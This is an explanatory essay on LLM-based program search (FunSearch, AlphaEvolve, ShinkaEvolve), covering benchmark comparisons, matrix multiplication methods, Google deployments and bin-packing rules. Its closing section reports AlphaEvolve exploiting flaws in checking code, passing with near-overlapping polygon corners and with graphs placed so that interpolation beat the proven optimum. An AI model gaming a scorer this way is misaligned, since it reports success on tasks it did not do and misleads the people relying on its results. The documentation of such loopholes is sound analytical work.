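The researchers took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 of model calls per problem. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompt, with as little expert knowledge as possible. Each program could run for up to five minutes. ShinkaEvolve was not competitive with its default settings, so they adjusted some of them. Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, which makes it less likely that the researchers put it at a disadvantage by mistake.

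In the table, "up" means that higher values are better. The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, since AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem | Better | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Down | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
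| Second autocorrelation inequality | Up | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Down | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Down | 0.380927 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Up | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Down | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
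| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Up | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Up | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Up | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods reached the same value on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve four times and lost three times, while independent sampling won twice and lost five times. ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each beat the record from before AlphaEvolve on four problems, and independent sampling did so on two. Sequential sampling therefore looks about as good as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling somewhat worse. The two simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many of their programs can run at the same time.

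OpenEvolve did worse, but the comparison is less fair. It often crashed with the Gemini models, so the researchers ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. Even then, it completed only six of the nine problems.

Gideoni and colleagues found similar results on other tasks. On ten hard optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, a test of how well AI systems devise practical solution methods, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight when each generated 50 programs. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such contests, on six, while independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. Almost no program for the competitions ran at the first attempt, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model uses the error messages to repair its code.

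These results suggest that showing the model earlier attempts and giving it feedback about errors both help on some tasks. Islands and careful selection by score, which make up most of the code in the elaborate systems, produced no detectable improvement in these tests.

This seems to conflict with the FunSearch experiments, because FunSearch without evolution is independent sampling, and it did badly. Differences in the models and programs may explain the conflict. Codey was a much weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its programs could only assign priorities to vectors. A program in the later study could run its own numerical optimisation for five minutes, so a single sample might already do a lot of searching. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies differ in model, task and type of program.

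### Expert hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains much more than the problem, which is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It also includes the best known sum, advice to use circles of different sizes, suggestions for what to put in the corners and along the edges, and the name of a suitable optimisation library.

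ShinkaEvolve reached its developers' published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with the minimal prompt. This is weak evidence that the hints help, since a gap this large in their favour would appear one time in five even if they had no effect. Gideoni and colleagues also gave ShinkaEvolve's prompt to the simple methods, and the results got worse, falling from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints in response to mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make.

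In published comparisons, each system often gets a different prompt, so a system can look more efficient because its prompt contains more of the answer. The hints are also a hidden human contribution, since someone had to know or find out that the corners and edges needed attention.

### Picking winners from noisy scores

A cap set program gets the same score every time it runs. An agent scaffold, a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question, can score differently from run to run because the model's answers vary.

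Gideoni and colleagues searched for scaffolds that answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and independent sampling. Each search ran its scaffolds three times on the 30 questions from 2024. The researchers then tested the highest-scoring scaffold from each search on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for all three. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy fell by only about 5% with plain majority voting, in which the model answers each question five or ten times and the most common answer is chosen. Majority voting also beat all the scaffolds that the searches had selected.

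The searches had mostly selected scaffolds that scored well by chance. With three attempts per question, a scaffold's measured accuracy has a random error of about two percentage points. Among 50 equally good scaffolds, the highest scorer will therefore appear about 4.5 points better than it is. When the researchers tested the winners again with ten attempts per question, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling were indistinguishable.

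To fix this, they test every scaffold with a few repetitions and then retest the top fifth with more, which they estimate takes half as much computation as testing every scaffold thoroughly. With this change and a more robust way of comparing the scores, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as a simple majority vote over ten answers.

### How far the comparison reaches

The mathematical comparison uses a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. The result of a single run depends heavily on luck, as in circle packing, where only one run in three succeeded. A score of four wins to three could easily reverse, so the study can't rule out a modest advantage for either method.

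The budgets were also small. On four of the nine problems, no method with $20 reached even the pre-AlphaEvolve record. The kissing number problem, for example, asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions that record was 592, and the best result in the study was 438. On problems like this the study compares early progress, and a more elaborate loop might do better later in a long search. Gideoni and colleagues think their findings probably hold for larger budgets too. They cite 2026 work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars on each experiment and found that a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

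Other papers claim gains from better loops, including SeaEvo and TurboEvolve in 2026. Peran and colleagues describe two earlier examples, ReEvo and EoH. ReEvo has the model compare two programs and suggest in writing how to improve them, and it produced leading methods for six types of problem in about five minutes each. EoH evolves a plain-language description of each idea alongside the code, and it found better bin-packing rules than FunSearch with far fewer model calls. But EoH used GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind FunSearch's published results, which may explain some of the reduction in calls. Such claims are convincing only if the loop beats simple sampling with the same model, prompt, search space and budget.

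### Changing the problem instead of the search

The largest improvement in Gideoni and colleagues' study was on the uncertainty inequality, and it came from a change unrelated to the loop. The inequality relates a function *f* to its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Let *A(f)* be the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. For symmetric functions where neither *f* nor *f̂* is positive at zero, the product *A(f)·A(f̂)* can't fall below some constant *C*. Nobody knows *C* exactly, but the product for any such function is an upper limit on it, so the task is to find a function with a small product.

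Mathematicians had narrowed the search to functions of the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) · e^(−πx²)

where the *H*s are standard polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, evaluated at √(2π)·x. These functions equal their own Fourier transforms, and requiring *f*(0) = 0 leaves only three numbers to choose. By choosing them numerically, the mathematicians had reached a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved it to 0.3521.

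Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new set-up improved the limit by 0.0039, roughly 20 times the largest gain any search had made with the old set-up.

They also tried the reverse, restricting the allowed solutions. When they capped the radius of each circle in the packing problem at 0.1, all three methods fell to the same total, 2.514. All three also tied on Erdős's problem, at 0.3824, when the functions were limited to ten steps.

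They conclude that the search space matters far more than the search method. This is convincing for the cases they tested, but those cases favour the conclusion. With three numbers to choose, any competent optimiser will find the best values, so the methods were bound to tie and only a larger space could help. For the kissing number, however, the set-up already allows much better answers than any of the $20 searches found, so the search itself falls short.

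A smaller search space can work better, as FunSearch's work on admissible sets shows. These sets give a lower limit on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. FunSearch's first program raised the limit from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and noticed that it handled the 12 coordinates in four groups of three. They checked the set it had built and found that rotating the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which let FunSearch handle far higher dimensions, and the limit rose to 2.2202. This gain was more than four times the first, although the limit is still far below the proven maximum of 2.756.

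In both examples people changed the set-up, once because they knew the mathematics of Hermite polynomials and once because they could read the code the search produced. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve all leave the set-up to their users, who write the scoring function and decide what kind of solution it accepts.

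## AlphaEvolve's programs compared with hand-written code

DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 with a new method for multiplying matrices and four improvements to Google's own computing systems. A year later it published a longer list of uses inside and outside Google. Many of the programs AlphaEvolve produced were alternatives to code or formulas that people had written. DeepMind mentions only one that it chose over a neural network trained to do the same task.

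### Why people count multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. Each entry of the product C = AB combines a row of A with a column of B. For 2×2 matrices the first entry is

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁

and the other three have the same form, so the schoolbook method takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found formulas that need only seven multiplications:

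```
p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)            p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22            p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11            p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6         c12 = p1 + p2
c21 = p3 + p6                   c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3
```

In c12, for example, the two terms a11·b22 cancel and leave a11·b12 + a12·b22, which is the right answer.

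This is inefficient for single numbers, because it saves one multiplication but requires 14 more additions. But the entries can themselves be matrices, so the same formulas work on large matrices cut into four blocks each. Strassen's formulas allow this because they never swap the order of a product, which would usually change the result for matrices. Multiplying two *m*×*m* blocks by the schoolbook method takes about 2m³ operations and adding them takes only m², so for large blocks, multiplication accounts for almost all the operations.

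A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's formulas multiply two such matrices using seven block products of seven multiplications each, for a total of 49 instead of the schoolbook 64. A method that multiplies *n*×*n* matrices with *R* multiplications takes time proportional to N^(log_n R) when applied recursively to *N*×*N* matrices. The exponent is 3 for the schoolbook method, 2.807 for Strassen's and 2.792 for a method that uses 48 multiplications in the 4×4 case. Removing one multiplication would therefore make the method faster for all sufficiently large matrices, but only slightly.

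### AlphaTensor's game and AlphaEvolve's search program

Any method of this kind is a list of products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B, and further weights determine how much of the product is added to each entry of C. The method is correct if all unwanted terms cancel. For 4×4 matrices, this condition can be written as 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, called the Brent equations, and a method with 48 products has 2,304 weights to choose. Solving the equations is extremely hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution in moments.

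DeepMind first worked on the problem with AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaDev. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the equations into a single-player game. The player starts with a three-dimensional table that records which terms the answer must contain. Each move adds one product to the method and subtracts its contribution from the table, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Most of the interesting sizes offer more than 10^12 moves at each step, so the network samples moves instead of ranking them all. The researchers also trained it on puzzles they made by choosing random products first and adding up their contributions.

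AlphaTensor found a 4×4 method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. For 4×4 matrices, it found more than 14,000 new methods, all with 49 multiplications. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) writes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that DeepMind concedes it could not extend AlphaTensor beyond matrix multiplication.

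AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for methods, rather than searching for them directly. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard numerical program that starts from random weights, measures how far they are from satisfying the equations, and uses calculus to reduce the error, much as people train a neural network. They scored each version of the program by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how many of its random starts reached that number. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve rewrote much of the program, adding, for example, random noise and a penalty that pushes the weights towards whole and half numbers. The scoring function rounds the weights to such numbers before it checks the equations, so a successful method is exactly correct.

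The evolved programs reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes, including 4×4, where AlphaEvolve found a method that uses complex numbers and needs 48 multiplications. Evolution seems to have helped here. In tests with three runs per setting, AlphaEvolve did worse when the language model always received the starting program instead of evolved ones.

The search space also mattered. The researchers' starting program already used complex weights, while AlphaTensor's weights were limited to small sets of numbers, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, later proved that no whole-number method is equivalent to AlphaEvolve's, so AlphaTensor could not have found AlphaEvolve's method with whole-number weights.

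### Whether the 48-multiplication method was new

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve was the first to find a way to multiply two complex 4×4 matrices using 48 scalar multiplications, after 56 years without progress. This claim needs two qualifications.

First, 48 multiplications were already enough for anyone who wanted to multiply only grids of ordinary numbers. An old trick rewrites x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ as

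(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The product x₁x₂ involves only a row of A and y₁y₂ only a column of B, so each is calculated just once for a whole row or column of the answer. A 4×4 product then needs 32 multiplications of the first type, plus eight for the rows and eight for the columns, for a total of 48. But the trick assumes that x₂y₂ = y₂x₂, which fails for blocks, so the method can't be applied recursively. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote, but their claim concerns only methods that also work on blocks.

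The second qualification is more serious, because Igor Kaporin of the Russian Academy of Sciences had announced a method that does work on blocks. His *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (2024) reports one with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and another with 32 for a 2×4 matrix times a 4×5 matrix. AlphaEvolve's table lists both counts as its own improvements. Kaporin used no language model. He used the symmetries of the problem to reduce the number of unknowns and equations several times over, then solved the remaining equations with a numerical least-squares method, as he also describes in *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares* (2024).

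Kaporin therefore seems to have reached 48 first. AlphaEvolve may still have been first with an exact method, since the reference list of *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* describes his scheme as verified "up to the floating point tolerance", meaning up to rounding error. The two methods are also not equivalent, since Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's has no equivalent that uses only real numbers, while AlphaEvolve's does.

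### Whether it is useful

Davis doubted that the method had much practical value, mainly because it uses complex numbers. Most applications multiply real matrices, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones. He calculated that a real 4×4 product would take between 50 and 144 real multiplications, more than Strassen's 49, depending on how many of the method's 48 multiplications are complex.

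This objection lasted only a few weeks. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found an equivalent method whose weights are all ordinary fractions. They used the fact that

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

for any invertible matrices U, V and W. One can transform A and B in this way, apply AlphaEvolve's method, and undo the transformation at the end. All of this only changes the weights, so the number of multiplications stays at 48, and for a suitable choice of U, V and W the imaginary parts disappear. The three researchers found that choice through the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method and some educated guesses. Moran and colleagues have since turned this into a general procedure that either finds a fractional version of a given method or proves that none exists. The University of Lille's catalogue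 of such methods lists the fractional version as matching the best known count.

The additions are a more lasting problem. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, give a version with these costs, which can be set against the older methods:

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Additions and other simple operations | Total |
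|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Strassen's formulas, applied twice | 49 | 198 | 247 |
| Fractional version of AlphaEvolve's method | 48 | 284 | 332 |

For a grid of 16 ordinary numbers, the new method does about three times as much work as the schoolbook one. Modern processors add about as fast as they multiply, as a contributor points out in *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a discussion on the Julia programming language forum. The method can help only when each multiplication takes far longer than each other operation, as with large blocks. For blocks m numbers wide, it saves one block product compared with Strassen's formulas, or about 2m³ operations, but needs 86 more simple block operations of m² each. It therefore breaks even when the blocks are about 44 numbers wide, and even for enormous blocks a single round saves at most 1/49 of the work, or about 2%. This estimate ignores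 the time spent moving data, and Moran and colleagues note that fast methods are often slower than the schoolbook one in practice.

Accuracy also matters, because computers round numbers and fast methods tend to amplify the rounding errors. The 2026 version has the lowest error of any known fast method by one standard measure, and it was almost always the most accurate of the methods compared in tests on random matrices. Strassen's method still has the better guarantee by another measure. The tests did not measure running time.

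The advance is modest even in theory, because mathematicians have methods with an exponent of about 2.371, although these would be faster only for astronomically large matrices. Still, the result is stronger evidence about program search than its practical value suggests, because a general system beat both a famous human formula and DeepMind's own specialised system on a problem where the answer can be checked.

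### Four changes to Google's computing systems

The other results from 2025 concern software and hardware that Google runs. Its own staff measured or checked all of them.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | What it competed with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | The rule already in use | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| Rule for splitting up matrix products in Gemini's training | A rule designed by experts | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% |
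| Attention code for one transformer on graphics chips | Code optimised by a compiler | 32% faster, with 15% for the surrounding steps |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | The engineers' optimised design | No figure |

The scheduling rule is the easiest to understand. Each job needs some processor time and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors go to waste. Google's scheduler, Borg, first works out which machines could run a job, and the rule then ranks them. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule is

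score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines where the job would use similar shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores −4.875, because the job would use half its free processors but only an eighth of its free memory, which could strand the rest of the memory.

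Novikov and colleagues developed the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on more recent workloads not used in the search. After Google deployed the rule across all its data centres, measurements there confirmed the gain. This result is the best supported of the four because it was measured in real use, not only in the test that guided the search. The rule chooses only among machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule would waste capacity without breaking anything.

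The Gemini result concerns a kernel, a small program tuned for a particular chip, that multiplies large matrices piece by piece. The best size for the pieces depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and the researchers tested it on the other half. The rule can affect the kernel's speed but not its correctness, because it doesn't change the arithmetic. If a 23% faster kernel shortened training by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. According to DeepMind's technical paper, AlphaEvolve reduced the engineering time from several months to days. The launch announcement by Novikov and colleagues gives the earlier figure as weeks.

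Attention is the central operation of a transformer, and most systems compute it with a routine called FlashAttention. A compiler translates FlashAttention into detailed instructions for the chip, and AlphaEvolve modified these instructions, which engineers rarely edit. The researchers compared every modified version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The speedup applies to one configuration of one model, so it shows how much the compiler missed in that case but doesn't establish how much faster attention could be in general.

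The circuit change is the weakest result. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit description, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the design software that engineers use later in the process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

Davis, who is sceptical about much of the publicity, calls the computing results impressive but says DeepMind has published too little for him to judge them in depth. He also asks how much human time and computing AlphaEvolve's results took, and how many attempts failed. Without those figures, readers cannot weigh the programs' gains against the resources used to produce them.

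### What DeepMind reported in May 2026

In a post on DeepMind's website, Novikov and colleagues list many further uses of AlphaEvolve, some by customers of Google Cloud, which had offered it in a private preview since December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). All the figures below come from DeepMind's post, which doesn't describe how they were measured.

| Task | Type of system | Self-reported gain |
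|---|---|---|
| Reorganising stored data in Spanner, Google's database | Ordinary code | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Compiling software | Ordinary code | Programs take up nearly 9% less storage |
| Choosing what to keep in fast memory | Ordinary code | Two days of work instead of months |
| Planning delivery routes at FM Logistic | Ordinary code | 10.4% better than earlier optimised routes |
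| Simulating chip manufacture at Substrate | Ordinary code | Several times faster |
| Simulating molecules on a quantum processor | Quantum circuits | Errors ten times lower than with conventionally optimised circuits |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | Neural network | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Balancing electricity grids | Neural network | Workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
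| Predicting natural disasters | Machine-learning models | Accuracy up 5% |
| Training a large model at Klarna | Neural network | Twice as fast, with better quality |
| Modelling forces between atoms at Schrödinger | Machine-learning model | About four times as fast to train and run |
| Advertising models at WPP | Machine-learning models | 10% more accurate than manually optimised ones |

The list is good evidence that AlphaEvolve is useful for many kinds of problem, which was still an open question for FunSearch when DeepMind announced it. But it is poor evidence about the size of the gains, because DeepMind chose the examples, several have no clear baseline, and no failures are included. Some of the uses may also be small. FM Logistic saves over 15,000 kilometres a year, and if that is 10.4% of the total, its routes total only about 145,000 kilometres a year.

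### What the programs beat

People wrote or designed most of the baselines, such as Strassen's formulas, Google's scheduling rule and the experts' rule for Gemini's kernel. AlphaEvolve has produced code competitive with such baselines many times. People had worked hard on several of them, so neglected code doesn't explain all the wins.

In other cases AlphaEvolve beat an earlier automatic method. For at least five of its 14 matrix sizes, the previous record came from other search programs, most of them numerical solvers written for this purpose. For example, a custom search had found a way to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix with 62 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one with 61. For two 4×4 matrices, AlphaEvolve also needed fewer than the 49 multiplications that AlphaTensor's trained network had reached in ordinary arithmetic. The attention code is another such case, since the most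 direct comparison is with a compiler.

Scheduling is the only case in which DeepMind reports that a program beat a network trained to do the task directly. AlphaTensor doesn't count, because its network looked for ways to multiply matrices but didn't multiply them itself. Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose the evolved scheduling rule over deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from trial and error. They say the rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. This kind of result would support the proposal to replace networks with code, but they give no figures for the network and don't say how much effort went into it. The task is also unusually favourable to code, because the rule depends on just two numbers, *c* and *m*. Michaud, Liu and Tegmark's experiments had already shown that simple classical methods can beat networks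 when there are only one or two inputs.

The remaining results do little to move abilities out of neural networks and into code. Ordinary programs already handled matrix multiplication, database maintenance and route planning. About half the entries in the 2026 list improve a neural network or another learned model without replacing it. For example, the model that corrects DNA sequences now makes fewer mistakes, but it is still a neural network, and proving anything about it is no easier.

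Improvements of this kind can make distillation into code less attractive. A program that replaces a network recovers its fixed cost through cheaper runs, and a faster network reduces the saving per run. Suppose the program costs 600 units to obtain and 4 per run, while the network costs 10 per run. The program then breaks even after 100 runs. If better kernels reduce the network's cost to 8 per run, the program breaks even after 150. AlphaEvolve could also speed up the replacement program, but only once someone has a program that does the network's job.

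## The scoring function: what can be searched for and how scores mislead

Program searches generate far more candidates than people could read, and most are useless, so an automatic score has to pick out the good ones. The search then improves whatever the scoring function measures, even where this differs from what the user wanted.

### What a usable score requires

A score should require little computation and be exact, hard to exploit and representative of real use. The first requirement tends to conflict with the other three, because a test that needs less computation usually covers fewer cases or measures them less precisely.

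The search has to score every candidate program. If each program used the full 30 seconds that FunSearch allows for the cap set problem, testing a million programs would take almost a year on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer programs, so Novikov and colleagues think it is feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each one. They exclude tasks that require manual experiments.

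Staged evaluation, as in AlphaEvolve, reduces testing time. Suppose a full test takes an hour and a rough one takes a minute. Testing 1,000 programs fully takes 1,000 hours. Giving all of them the rough test and only the best 100 the full one takes about 117 hours. This works only if both tests rank programs in roughly the same order. If the rough test uses small inputs, a program that does badly on those but very well on large ones would never reach the full test.

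An inexact score favours lucky programs, as happened with the agent scaffolds for mathematics questions. Even an exact score may be too coarse to guide a search. If every failed program scores 0, one that almost works scores the same as a nonsensical one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch, since nobody knew how to grade a partial proof. (Language models have since proved open theorems by other means.) They contrast theorem proving with a logic puzzle in which a program must satisfy as many conditions as possible, where the number satisfied is a natural score.

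In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching cylinders, because it rewards moving two cylinders closer before they touch.

### Online bin packing

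In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before it sees the next. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. The standard hand-written rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. A simpler rule, first fit, puts it into the first bin with room.

FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a new rule for choosing the bin. The score was the number of bins used in excess of a theoretical minimum. In one version of the task, bins hold 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The search used 20 test cases of 120 items each. The resulting rule looks only at how much space the item would leave in each bin:

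| Space left after adding the item | Priority of the bin |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

The item goes into the bin with the highest priority, or the first such bin if there is a tie. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and two bins have 65 and 90 units free. Best fit puts the item in the bin with 65, leaving 15 units that no later item can use because the smallest is 20. FunSearch's rule gives that bin a priority of 0.97 and the other 0.99, so the item goes into the emptier bin and leaves 40 units there. The bin with 65 units free stays available for a later item of 58 to 65 units, which would fill or nearly fill it.

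Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found that most of the table is unnecessary. An empty bin always has more than 21 units left after any item, so a bin with priority 0.99 is always available. The rule therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units, so the different priorities within that range have no effect. In practice, the rule uses best fit if the item would leave at most 7 units in some bin, and otherwise uses the first bin where it would leave more than 21.

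FunSearch also evolved a rule for sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report these percentages of excess bins, where OR1 to OR4 are public test sets of the first type with increasing numbers of items:

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
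| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The search did not use these test sets, so the gains are real for this kind of input. But best fit is a weak baseline here because it is a general rule that is not based on any assumption about the sizes of later items, while FunSearch could exploit the absence of items smaller than 20. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on these particular size distributions, so there was no specialised human rule to compare FunSearch with.

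Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. If placing the item would leave some bin with at most *a* units free, the item goes into the fullest such bin. Otherwise, it goes into a bin that would have at least about *b* units left, or into a new one. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on item sizes from 20 to 100. A version for the Weibull sizes beat FunSearch's other rule by 0.12%. Choosing the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them, so FunSearch deserves some credit for their rule.

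### How the evolved rules did on other inputs

The rule for sizes from 20 to 100 depends on having many items still to come, because it keeps bins open for later items that would fill them closely. With few items, such items often don't arrive. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit did better on average when there were fewer than about 90 items. If staged evaluation had started with a quick test of 50 items per case, it would therefore have ranked this rule below best fit, although the rule does clearly better on longer sequences.

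*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested the rules much more widely. It compared five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, with five hand-written ones on 6,064 cases from 12 collections, covering many bin capacities and item sizes. Best fit came first overall. FunSearch's rule for sizes from 20 to 100 came second, although it was never the sole winner on any collection. The Weibull rule came last on every collection and won only one case. Its overall excess-bins figure was 113.21, against 5.85 for best fit.

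The second place probably makes FunSearch's rule look more general than it is. In many of the collections, bins hold thousands of units, and an item rarely leaves a gap of 21 or less. The rule then gives almost every bin the same priority and takes the first one, so it behaves like first fit. It does reasonably well on these inputs because its evolved part is hardly ever used.

Sim and colleagues also adjusted the numerical constants in the evolved rules and found little improvement. They suggest that the rules are too specialised for tuning to help. However, they tuned each rule on the kind of input it had evolved on, so their test can't show whether new constants would help on other inputs. Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution they tried, and their two-threshold rules beat both best fit and the evolved rules on all of them. The underlying idea therefore works on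 other long sequences with few small items, but not with the evolved constants.

Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that the evolved code is easy to understand. The Weibull rule is only a few lines long, but one line subtracts the previous bin's priority from each bin's own for no obvious reason. They could not work out the rule's behaviour by reading it, so they recorded its choices over thousands of items, as they would have done with a neural network. They found that it tends to avoid leaving gaps smaller than about 20 units, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. A short program with a high score can therefore still be hard to understand. FunSearch's cap set program was also hard to read, but anyone could check the set it produced. A packing rule can't be checked this way because its value depends on inputs that haven't arrived yet.

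### Loopholes in the score

In bin packing, the score measured the right thing but on too narrow a range of inputs. Other scoring functions contain mistakes that let a program score well without doing the task. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's checking code.

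One problem is to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Because computers round numbers, the first checker counted distances as equal if they were close enough. A polygon could then pass with several corners almost on top of one another, since their distances from any other corner would be nearly identical. The researchers fixed this by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowding the corners made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none with four.

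A subtler mistake arose in a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines called edges. Let *ρ* be the fraction of all pairs of points joined by an edge, and *t* the fraction of all triples of points that form a triangle. The problem is to find the smallest possible *t* for every *ρ*. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The scoring program plotted each graph at (*ρ*, *t*), joined neighbouring plotted points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area was better.

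The score soon became better than the proven optimum. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. For example, the smallest possible *t* is 0 at *ρ* = 1/2 and 2/9 at *ρ* = 2/3. Halfway between them, the straight line is at 0.111 and the true curve is at 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its graphs where the straight lines cut off as much of the curve as possible.

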